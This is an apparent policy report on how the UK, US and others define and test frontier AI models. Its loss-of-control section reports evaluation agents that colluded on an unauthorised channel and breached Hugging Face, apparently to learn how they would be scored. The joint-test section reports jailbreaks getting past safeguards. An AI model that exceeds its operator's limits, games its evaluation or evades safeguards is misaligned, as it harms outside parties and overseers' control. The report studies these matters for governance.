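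All three definitions require a single incident. If fraudsters used a model to steal $200,000 from each of 10,000 businesses, the total would be $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. A prosecutor might argue that a coordinated campaign is one incident, and none of the texts rules this out. The texts also give no probability at which a risk becomes "material", so a developer that sees a one in 10,000 chance of a very large disaster has to decide for itself whether its framework should address it.

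Applying any of these definitions requires evidence of what models can do and what risk they add. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one proposal for federal rules, argues that evaluators lack agreed methods for measuring loss of control, or even cyber and weapons capability. It compares this problem to the US government's failure to settle on a definition of a reportable cyber incident four years after a 2022 reporting law. The evidence varies widely between the three main risks.

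### Biology: a trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of marginal risk in biology, which took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The study used these models without their safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests.

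The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. They had no protocol, so they had to find a method themselves and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

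The main measure, registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

The interval is wide because the tasks were much harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Given five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result at the usual 5% level. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

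Other measures slightly favoured the AI group. At keeping human cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger, 79.7% against 62.5%, and was significant. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers also designed an analysis that pools all five tasks. It suggests that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

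For the three core tasks alone, the same analysis gives a factor of 1.32. If 1,000 similar novices tried the tasks with only the internet, about 66 would succeed at the trial's rate. With AI, that factor would raise the number to about 87. Those 87 would still be far from having a weapon, because the trial did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and it separately tested tasks that a real project would have to combine.

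People who used the models more did no better at the cell task, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice is unlikely to notice such errors. A trained biologist can catch them and ask better questions, so experts may gain more than novices did. The trial didn't test experts, which matters because the statutory phrase "expert-level assistance" doesn't limit who receives the help.

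All these results concern mid-2025 models. The participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Far more capable models have come out since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make weapons. Those safeguards are compatible with the trial's results, because a developer can have good reason for caution without having shown that the help would work in a laboratory.

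### Cyber-attacks: official forecasts

To judge the risk of cyber-attacks, governments have relied heavily on threat assessments, in which intelligence analysts weigh secret and public reports and estimate how likely a development is. In a British assessment from October 2023, excerpted in Job Market Monitor's *AI Capabilities and Risks in UK* (2023), analysts expected generative AI to amplify existing risks up to 2025 rather than create new ones. A few months later the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on computer security, forecast that AI would "almost certainly" (British analysts' term for a probability of about 95% or more) make cyber-attacks more frequent and more damaging over the next two years. Ilott and Leung cite this warning in *Our First Year* as part of the background to AISI's early work.

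In its next assessment, *Impact of AI on Cyber Threat from Now to 2027* (2025), the centre expected AI to shorten the time between the announcement of a software flaw and the first attacks that use it. It also expected a growing gap between organisations that keep up and those that don't. It judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 because they would still require skilled people.

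These forecasts give the direction of change with confidence but include little about its size. There is no control group, and readers can't check the secret reports. The assessments also combine attacks that need a frontier model with attacks that don't. Any competent model can write a convincing fraudulent email to a company's finance department. Finding an unknown flaw in well-tested software and building an attack on it is much harder, and the newest models seem better at this than older ones. AISI's cyber-range tests support this, although they measure success on a simulated network, not how much a model helps a criminal who already has hacking tools.

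Cyber-attack therefore meets the first condition for the difficult part of the work. The marginal risk is harder to judge because defenders use the same models. If early access under Order 14409 lets trusted partners repair flaws in their systems in time, a model may reduce total harm, but a small organisation with no one to install the repairs would not benefit.

### Loss of control: tests and the Hugging Face breach

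Until 2026, most of the evidence about loss of control came from tests of abilities a model would need to escape. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes tests of the separate steps by which a model might copy itself to other computers, such as obtaining computing power. The best models' success rate rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The tests took place in controlled conditions and evaluators told the models what to do, so the results don't show whether a model would try to copy itself without being told to.

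In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through an evaluation of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with OpenAI's agreement and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers a week after the attack ended.

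METR concluded that the agents' actions seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation would score them, not at gaining power or escaping permanently. But the agents went beyond their operator's limits in pursuing their task, worked together in a way the operator had not planned, and harmed an outside company. The breach casts doubt on the forecast that fully automated attacks were unlikely before 2027, though experts could dispute whether this one was advanced enough to count.

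The incident may not generalise to ordinary use, because the evaluation asked the agents to hack and most agents have no such instructions. These agents needed only to pick the wrong target. Poor containment also contributed, as it did in three breaches that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July, in which its models had reached the systems of real organisations during misconfigured tests. Better isolation might have prevented all of these incidents without making the models less willing to cross a boundary.

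Marginal risk is hard to apply to loss of control, because there is no human attempt to compare it with. The nearest comparison is older software that spread further than its author intended, such as the program by a student, Robert Morris, that disabled thousands of computers on the early internet in 1988. That program could use only the methods Morris had given it, whereas a capable agent can look for a new method when the first one fails, and this ability grows with general capability. Loss of control therefore meets the first condition fairly clearly, although its likelihood and scale remain very uncertain.

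Whether a breach like this one must be reported also depends on how each law is worded. If nobody suffered bodily injury, it would not be a reportable loss of control under California's law, however many agents took part. OpenAI might still have had to report it under a separate clause on models that deceive their developer, but only if the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, any loss of control is reportable, although the bill doesn't define the term. The federal version seems better here, because an incident that hurts nobody is the kind a government would want to learn from.

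### The objection about present harms

Some critics think the focus on catastrophic risks leaves people unprotected from harms that AI already causes. When AISI changed its name, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, said he was "deeply concerned" that it had cut bias from its scope. He warned in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the narrower approach could leave a range of harms unaddressed. The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change disappointing, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025).

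The usual reply is that these harms don't depend on frontier capability, so governments can regulate how models are used instead of the models themselves. An employer that rejects applicants because of their race breaks discrimination law whichever program it used. American states already largely take this approach. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* observes that most state AI laws and bills deal with bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers, and that New York's RAISE Act is unusual in dealing only with catastrophe. A compute threshold would make a discrimination law worse, because it would exempt the simple scoring programs that many employers and lenders use.

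This reply is convincing about where most of the rules should go, but less so when the fault lies in a model that many products share. Suppose a bank, a recruiter and a local council all build services on a general-purpose model that rates people who write in a certain dialect as less competent. None of them can inspect the training data, and a regulator that looks at one service will find only part of the problem. The developer could correct it once for everyone. But this is a reason for duties on widely used models, whether or not they are at the frontier. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by including the number of users among its criteria for designating a model.

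The reply also assumes that someone regulates the uses. Kyle told the UK Parliament that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, and gave as one example the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition that offered up to £400,000 for ways to reduce bias. AISI's budget is more than a hundred times that, though the comparison exaggerates the gap because existing equality and data-protection regulators do much more than a competition can. Still, ministers moved bias out of a well-funded institute without giving another body similar technical staff to test models for it.

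Attention to catastrophic risks may not have caused the neglect of other harms. If AISI stopped working on biological weapons risks, Britain would have no more protection against unfair hiring than it has now. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, participants at Bletchley discussed both kinds of harm, including disinformation and worsening inequality, but found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing. However, specialist staff and parliamentary time are limited, and a bill covering only frontier models would leave less of both for other harms.

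The AI Now Institute, an American research group, warns in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* that frontier models used in defence are themselves a security risk because they have weaknesses an enemy could exploit. It points to AISI's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory. All three American definitions exclude risks from lawful federal government activity, so they would not cover a lawful military operation in which a frontier model contributed to more than 50 deaths.

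In Congress, the distinction between harms from a model and harms from its use determines what states may still regulate. Saxena reports that the first federal draft of June 2026 would have blocked state laws on how developers build models for a period of three years, but left in place state rules on the use of AI and general privacy, consumer and civil-rights law. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told ArcaMax that this would stop state legislators from dealing with emerging harms. He is only partly right about unfair hiring, since a state could still penalise the employer. But Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, which are one of the few ways an outsider can trace a bias back to the model.

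## How the UK-US agreements work in practice

The United Kingdom and the United States have never agreed on a definition of a frontier model, but their testing institutes have published joint evaluations of three models. They could do this because the 2024 MoU let the institutes choose which models to test. However, the published summary of the MoU does not promise either institute access to models before release, and during 2026 British access to unreleased American models came to depend on US government decisions.

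### What the 2024 MoU promises

Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, and Michelle Donelan, then UK technology secretary, signed the MoU on 1 April 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises its key elements. The general aim is an "interoperable programme of work" on safety research, in which each institute can use the other's methods and results, but this does not include making the two countries' laws compatible.

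The most concrete promises concern testing. The institutes intend to develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods, infrastructure and procedures, so that each can interpret the other's scores. They also intend to carry out at least one joint test "on a publicly accessible model". Anyone can use such a model, so the institutes could have kept this promise without asking a developer for early access.

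The other promises are looser. The institutes will "explore" staff exchanges and collaborate on technical research about frontier models. They will share information across all their activities, with a broad exception for anything that national laws, regulations or contracts don't allow. AISI learns about unreleased models through agreements with their developers, and the MoU does not override any limits those agreements place on what AISI may pass on. Either government can also cut off an exchange by imposing an export control, without departing from the MoU.

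The summary uses the term "frontier AI" three times and never defines it. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* refers to "the most advanced AI models" and says the institutes will also develop evaluations for systems and agents. The vagueness did little harm because none of the promises depends on the term. Even the joint test only required a publicly accessible model, which could have been small and outdated.

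Donelan told Parliament that the institutes' joint work would put Britain in a good position to evaluate the next generation of advanced AI, according to UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). To evaluate a model before release, an institute needs access from the developer. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* lists shared model access as part of the agreement, but the government's summary does not mention shared access. In practice, each institute has relied on its own voluntary agreements with companies.

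### The joint tests of 2024

The institutes began exchanging results within months. In June 2024 AISI tested a near-final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its findings with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. That autumn the institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December.

Before release, each developer gave the institutes access to its model for a limited period and received their findings. The institutes published their results four weeks after release for Claude and 13 days after release for o1. OpenAI's safety report on o1 mentioned the tests but left out the results. Developers could therefore use the findings when deciding whether to release a model, but customers could not consult them when deciding whether to start using it on the first day.

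In the joint evaluations, each institute ran its own tests on the same model and compared the scores with those of similar models already available, as US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* explains. The institutes compared the upgraded Claude with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. When they evaluated o1, they added the upgraded Claude to these reference models.

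| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

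The figure for o1 on the British hacking challenges comes from the institutes' technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024). Their web summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, gives 36% instead. This may be a copying error, since 36% was also Claude's score from the previous month.

The American hacking challenges came from public competitions in which players search a computer system for a hidden piece of text. The testers counted a challenge as solved if any of o1's ten attempts succeeded. By this measure, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges, against 14 for the best reference model. It solved every challenge that any reference model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. Its average success rate on a single attempt was 35%, against 30% for the best reference model. The ten-attempt result matters more for an attacker who can retry without alerting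 anyone.

Only the US institute published results for biology. Both models answered research questions about as well as the reference models, and Claude scored well below human experts on most sets of questions. When the testers gave Claude specialist biology software, it sometimes beat the experts. Outside specialists helped the US testers with o1, including NSA and CISA staff who reviewed the model's hacking attempts. The NSA was therefore involved in this work well before Order 14409.

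The institutes also tested Claude's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Publicly available jailbreaks defeated the safeguards in most of the American tests, and AISI also routinely got past the safeguards. The institutes noted that judgments about which requests are harmful are often subjective, and that developers' approaches to acceptable use differ between the two countries.

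The joint UK-US report on o1 warns readers not to treat the results as evidence that a model is safe or suitable for release. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The testers built workarounds, but a version without these problems might have scored higher. They also spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a determined user could probably get better results from the model by spending more.

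The small number of tasks is another limit. If a model solves a share p of n challenges, the standard error, a measure of how far the score might differ on a similar set of challenges, is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / (n − 1))

Claude scored 32.5% on 40 challenges, with a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points. It trailed the best reference model by 2.5 points, or one challenge, which is almost no evidence of a difference in ability. The 17-point gap between o1 and the best reference model in software engineering is stronger evidence.

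### Choosing a model instead of defining one

The institutes' published accounts of the 2024 tests give no criteria for choosing the models. Both models came from companies that had recently signed access agreements with the US institute, and each was its company's latest release. In effect, the institutes treated a model as frontier if a leading developer was about to launch it and was willing to share it, and nobody had to estimate its training compute or prove that it matched its rivals.

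Because the selection was informal, the institutes could test models below the compute thresholds that some later laws set. Few models had passed 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold that California and New York adopted, even by mid-2025, so either of these two models may well have fallen below it.

The results also suggest that the British definition would have been hard to apply. On the hacking tests, o1 met the definition, but it fell well short in software engineering and missed by one point in general reasoning, a difference too small to mean much. A regulator could have reached either answer depending on which test it chose, and the institutes warned that their comparisons could not reliably rank the models.

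A fixed pass mark would have had a different problem, because the same models could score differently from one test to the next. In November, the institutes published scores for four models: the upgraded Claude and its three reference models. The highest score on the British tests of apprentice-level hacking was 36%. In December, the same four models served as the references for o1, and the best of them scored 46%. The most likely explanation is that AISI had changed its tasks, tools or scoring. A law with a pass mark of 40% would have excluded all four models in November and covered at least one of them in December, although their developers had not changed them.

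The third joint test departed even further from the written definitions. On 23 July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 a week earlier and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes tested only the model's hacking ability and found it significantly below that of the newest leading models.

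One test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. But Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On AISI's 32-step cyber range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from below 1% to about 45%.

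Under a strict reading of the British definition, these results suggest that Kimi K3 is not a frontier model, at least at hacking. It also falls outside the American review framework, because officials reportedly exempted open-weight models. The institutes still had good reason to test it, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks and Moonshot was about to publish its weights. The institutes seem to have asked whether the model might change what attackers could do, which is a more useful question than whether it was among the world's best.

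The lack of a rule for choosing models to test has weaknesses. Before a release, the institutes can test only what a developer offers, and a company that does not take part faces no formal finding. Limited staff time may also determine which models they test.

### From Paris to the Technology Prosperity Deal

The politics around the institutes changed quickly after the 2024 tests. In February 2025, Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris, which about 60 other countries endorsed. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, while Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his summit speech. Their reasons differed, so the refusals were weak evidence of a shared policy, although within months both governments had removed "safety"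 from their institutes' names.

In September 2025, during President Trump's state visit to Britain, the two governments signed another MoU, the Technology Prosperity Deal. Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* quotes its AI provisions. The governments said they would work on "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", build computing infrastructure, promote exports of chips, data centres and models, and develop AI standards. They would also use their expertise in measurement and evaluations "to enable adoption and advance our collective security". Adoption was a new purpose for evaluations, which the 2024 MoU had used for safety.

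Sarah Cameron, a lawyer at the firm, pointed out that Britain's AI plan stressed regulation, safety and the protection of citizens, but the deal's wording did not reflect this. She also noted that Britain had so far resisted American pressure to drop its digital services tax, which many people see as aimed at US technology companies.

In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Washington had suspended the deal because of wider trade disagreements, including that tax and British food standards. The institutes evidently kept working together, since they published the Kimi K3 assessment seven months later. Their MoU covered only technical work, which probably made it a less attractive target in a trade dispute.

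### The access dispute of 2026

In early June 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was for general use. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was among a handful of organisations that had access to both before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

By the time the minister spoke, nobody outside the company could use either model. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had sent Anthropic an export control directive. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes the directive's order to suspend access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and, read literally, AISI's British testers. Anthropic suspended both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

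The government cited national security. Anthropic believed the directive stemmed from research on a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and said the demonstration it had seen uncovered only a few minor flaws that were already known. Two days later, 54 cybersecurity professionals asked the government to lift the restrictions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*, they argued that other models, including Chinese ones, could already find insecure code. They were arguing about marginal risk, and the government had published no estimate of it.

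The restrictions ended in stages. By 29 June, a limited group had regained access to Mythos 5, and the White House had asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the directive on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and said it undercut global safety and governance.

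The MoU had given Britain no remedy, and the directive came from the department whose secretary had signed the MoU two years earlier. At a meeting in Seoul, delegates from national AI safety institutes asked to receive relevant information from Washington before it took similar steps, according to Yoo (2026) in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. The Financial Times then reported that the company had not let AISI test the model beforehand, although comparable American organisations had access. TNW, which had not independently verified the report, noted in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* that Anthropic had given the EU's cybersecurity agency the older Mythos 5.

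AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later confirmed the main point in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as saying that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" when it came out. Anthropic did not explain its decision publicly, and the reason is still unconfirmed. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. De Zoete also wrote that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which began two days after Mythos 5.1's. So at the start of September there was no complete ban on sharing new American models with Britain.

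Late that month, Politico reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. Neither company answered ITPro's questions before ITPro published its article.

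If that is right, AISI could test Mythos 5 and Astra earlier only because American officials finished first and left it some time. Going second can easily leave AISI no time to test a model before launch. Suppose a developer has a model ready three weeks before launch, and American officials take 16 days to examine it. AISI then has five days, which is very little for tests that need several rounds of adjustment. If officials used the full 30 days that Order 14409 allows, AISI would not get access before the launch unless the developer postponed it.

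On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the government had worked with Washington "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit called this a reversal of American policy, but the word "retain" implies that Britain had never lost access. The Indian Express pointed out that ministers had never confirmed a general loss.

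He named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google was not one of the companies in Politico's report, so the announcement does not show which Anthropic or OpenAI models AISI had received, or when. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when it relied on another country's technology. He attributed his confidence to conversations with the Americans, but did not mention any written commitment resulting from them.

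The dispute makes AISI's position at home more awkward. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. A statutory right to test models would help if a developer simply chose to refuse access. It would help much less if the developer had received a US export control directive, because the company would then have to break either British or American law, or keep the model out of Britain.

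Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plans of 30 November depend on the same access. According to 10 Downing Street, he offered AISI's expertise to other countries to help make frontier models safe, and asked the companies to work with it on new standards. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that AISI had warned him there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. AISI can investigate that only by testing such systems, and American companies build most of them.

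### The agreements with Australia and Canada

Britain has also been building ties with countries that face the same dependence. In April 2026 Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work. She insisted cooperation with these "middle powers" would not weaken the relationship with the United States, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*.

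DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes an MoU that Narayan signed with Australia in Canberra on 25 May. In October, Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 partnership in a statement that The St Kitts Nevis Observer reproduced.

| Subject | United States, 2024 | Australia, May 2026 | Canada, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Shared approach and at least one joint test | Best practice for evaluations | Explore "coordinated evaluation activities" |
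| Information | Across all activities, subject to law and contracts | Frontier capabilities and research findings | Capabilities, risks and methods, with Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports |
| Staff exchanges | To explore | Possible | To explore |
| Standards | Work with other governments on standards for testing, development and use | International best practice for testing | Interoperable standards and priorities for common ones |

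None of the three published accounts defines frontier AI. The Canadian statement goes furthest on standards. Its aim is interoperable standards that would "enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". If Britain and Canada agreed on how a developer should protect its model weights, for example, each could accept the same evidence that the developer had done so. The statement commits them to collaborate on the standards but does not promise such acceptance, and it refers to recognising practices rather than test results or certificates.

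Canada's agreement is also the only one of the three to mention the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Officials could use Five Eyes channels to exchange details too sensitive for an ordinary research partnership, such as a method of attack that a model had discovered. But intelligence partners normally need the originating country's permission to pass material on, so the US government could still control much of what Britain tells Canada about American models.

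The agreements with Australia and Canada can't replace access to the models. The two countries can provide AISI with researchers, test tasks and a second opinion, and all three countries could avoid designing the same tests separately by pooling their work. But neither Australia nor Canada can make an American company hand over an unreleased model. The three countries might have a little more bargaining power if they acted together, because a developer that wants government customers in all three would have a reason to satisfy a common request.

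### What more dependable access would require

A stronger UK-US agreement would need the support of the officials who now control access. The 2024 MoU covers the two institutes, but in 2026 the Commerce Secretary and, reportedly, the White House made the important decisions. TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* says that developers' lists of early partners now need explicit government approval, although an official said participation was voluntary. A promise from the American institute, now CAISI, would not bind the people who approve the lists.

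The two governments could agree that AISI receives each model at the same time as the American testers, unless a named official objects in writing within a few days. The United States could still withhold a model for security reasons, but Britain would learn promptly that the model existed and that Washington had decided to withhold it. AISI apparently could not count on this in September.

Washington's concern about security is reasonable, since secrets could leak from every additional organisation with access. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* sets out ways for outsiders to evaluate models securely and recommends that security concerns should not impede safety-critical work. British testers with security clearance could, for instance, work inside an American facility, so that neither the model nor the detailed results left the country.

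Alternatively, AISI could send its private tests to the American institute and receive only the scores. This would be quicker to arrange and would reveal almost nothing about the model, but AISI would have to disclose its tasks. It also couldn't watch the model fail and adjust the tools, as the testers did with o1, so it would struggle to tell whether a low score meant that the model was weak or only that the test environment didn't suit it. Having its own staff run the tests would be worth the extra negotiation for the few models each year that matter most.

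## What international standards bodies have defined

The United Kingdom and the United States have both accepted an international definition of an AI system, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wrote in 2019 and revised in 2023. International work on frontier models is much less advanced. Technical standards bodies have drafted a definition of a foundation model, but it does not specify a level of capability. Most of their other work covers how to test, secure and manage AI of every kind.

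### The OECD definition of an AI system

The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, including Britain and the United States. In 2019 its members adopted non-binding principles on AI. To make clear to governments what the principles covered, they defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define.

OECD members approved a revised definition of an AI system in November 2023, and the OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum the following March. The revision adds "content" to the list of outputs, so it clearly covers chatbots and image generators. Without that addition, an essay is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. The definition now also allows a system's objectives to be "explicit or implicit". This suits language models, which developers train on a narrow task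 such as predicting the next token, but which may pick up other, unstated aims from the data. The new text also describes a system as inferring from its input how to produce its outputs. The OECD includes both machine learning and knowledge-based programs, which reason from facts and rules that people have entered.

The OECD's 2019 definition had AI systems operating "with varying levels" of autonomy. The OECD worried that readers might think a single system's autonomy rises and falls, when members meant that some systems are more autonomous than others. The new version makes this clear and adds that systems also differ in adaptiveness, because some, such as voice recognition that adjusts to its user, keep changing after deployment.

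The European Union was negotiating its AI Act at the time. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had defined AI partly by a list of techniques, which officials would have had to keep updating. Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the Act was expected to use the OECD's new wording instead, and the Act mostly does. But it also kept "varying levels of autonomy", a phrase the OECD had just replaced as ambiguous.

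In September 2024 Britain and the United States both signed a Council of Europe treaty on AI that uses almost exactly the OECD's definition. California's SB 53 uses much of the same language but applies it to an AI "model" rather than a system. US federal law still uses wording close to the OECD's 2019 version. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022), the main technical vocabulary for AI, also uses wording close to that version.

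| Text | Objectives | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Human-defined | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| US federal law | Human-defined | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| ISO/IEC 22989, 2022 | Human-defined | Content, forecasts, recommendations, decisions |
| OECD, 2023 | Explicit or implicit | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |
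| California SB 53, 2025 | Explicit or implicit | Any that can influence an environment |

The difference over objectives will seldom matter. People choose a language model's training task and method, so a court would probably reject a company's argument that its model falls outside the older wording because nobody defined its actual objectives.

The OECD argues that governments need common terms before they can work together on AI, and that these terms let them cooperate even when their rules differ. Its own definition of AI partly supports this argument, because EU and California laws describe AI in nearly the same way even though they regulate it very differently.

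### Why agreement on frontier models is harder

Governments can easily accept the OECD definition because it imposes no duties on anyone. Each legislature then decides which AI systems to regulate. Defining a frontier model means making that later decision, because the definition determines which few companies must hand over test results or report incidents. Most of these companies are American, so governments know roughly which countries' firms would be affected before they begin discussing a definition.

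The OECD definition also requires no measurement. An expert can usually tell whether a program infers its outputs by looking at how it works. Some cases are still hard, and in February 2025 the European Commission had to publish guidelines on which simple statistical programs fall outside the AI Act. Applying a definition of a frontier model requires counting operations or scoring tests, and there is no agreed way to do either.

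Frontier status is also hard to standardise because a model can stop matching the leading ones within months. A spam filter that met the definition of an AI system in 2019, by contrast, still meets it. A committee that meets twice a year can maintain a stable definition, but it would struggle to keep a list of leading models or a pass mark for a hacking test up to date.

Finally, the people who write international standards don't have the information they would need. Developers keep most details of their training runs private. The threshold in Order 14409 is classified, so National Security Agency officials could not realistically explain it to an international committee that includes China.

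The Bletchley Declaration shows that governments can still agree to define frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced models, though agreement seems easier when nobody has to work out which models qualify.

### How an international standard is made

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) together write most international AI standards. They set up their joint committee on AI, SC 42, in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, and each country has one vote. BSI, an independent body recognised by the British government, represents the United Kingdom. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation, represents the United States. According to ISO, ANSI also provides the committee's secretariat, which organises drafts and ballots but has no extra vote.

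NIST cannot cast the American vote because it is a government agency, but its staff help write American positions and draft texts. In Britain, BSI's committee on AI, ART/1, prepares the national position, and the public can comment on drafts.

A standard usually begins with a proposal from a national body. At least two-thirds of the participating members that vote must support it, and in a committee as large as SC 42, at least five countries must also promise to send experts. These experts write a draft and revise it until the committee thinks it is ready for the enquiry, a formal 12-week vote by national bodies. If the draft passes, the experts deal with the comments and may have to put a final version to another vote before ISO and IEC publish the standard.

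A draft passes the enquiry if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. Abstentions don't count. If 32 participating members vote and nobody else does, the draft needs at least 24 votes in favour. A vote of 22 to 10 would meet the two-thirds requirement but fail because more than a quarter of the votes were against. Britain and the United States have two votes between them, so they could not block a definition of a frontier model that most other members wanted. But neither country would have to put that definition into its laws.

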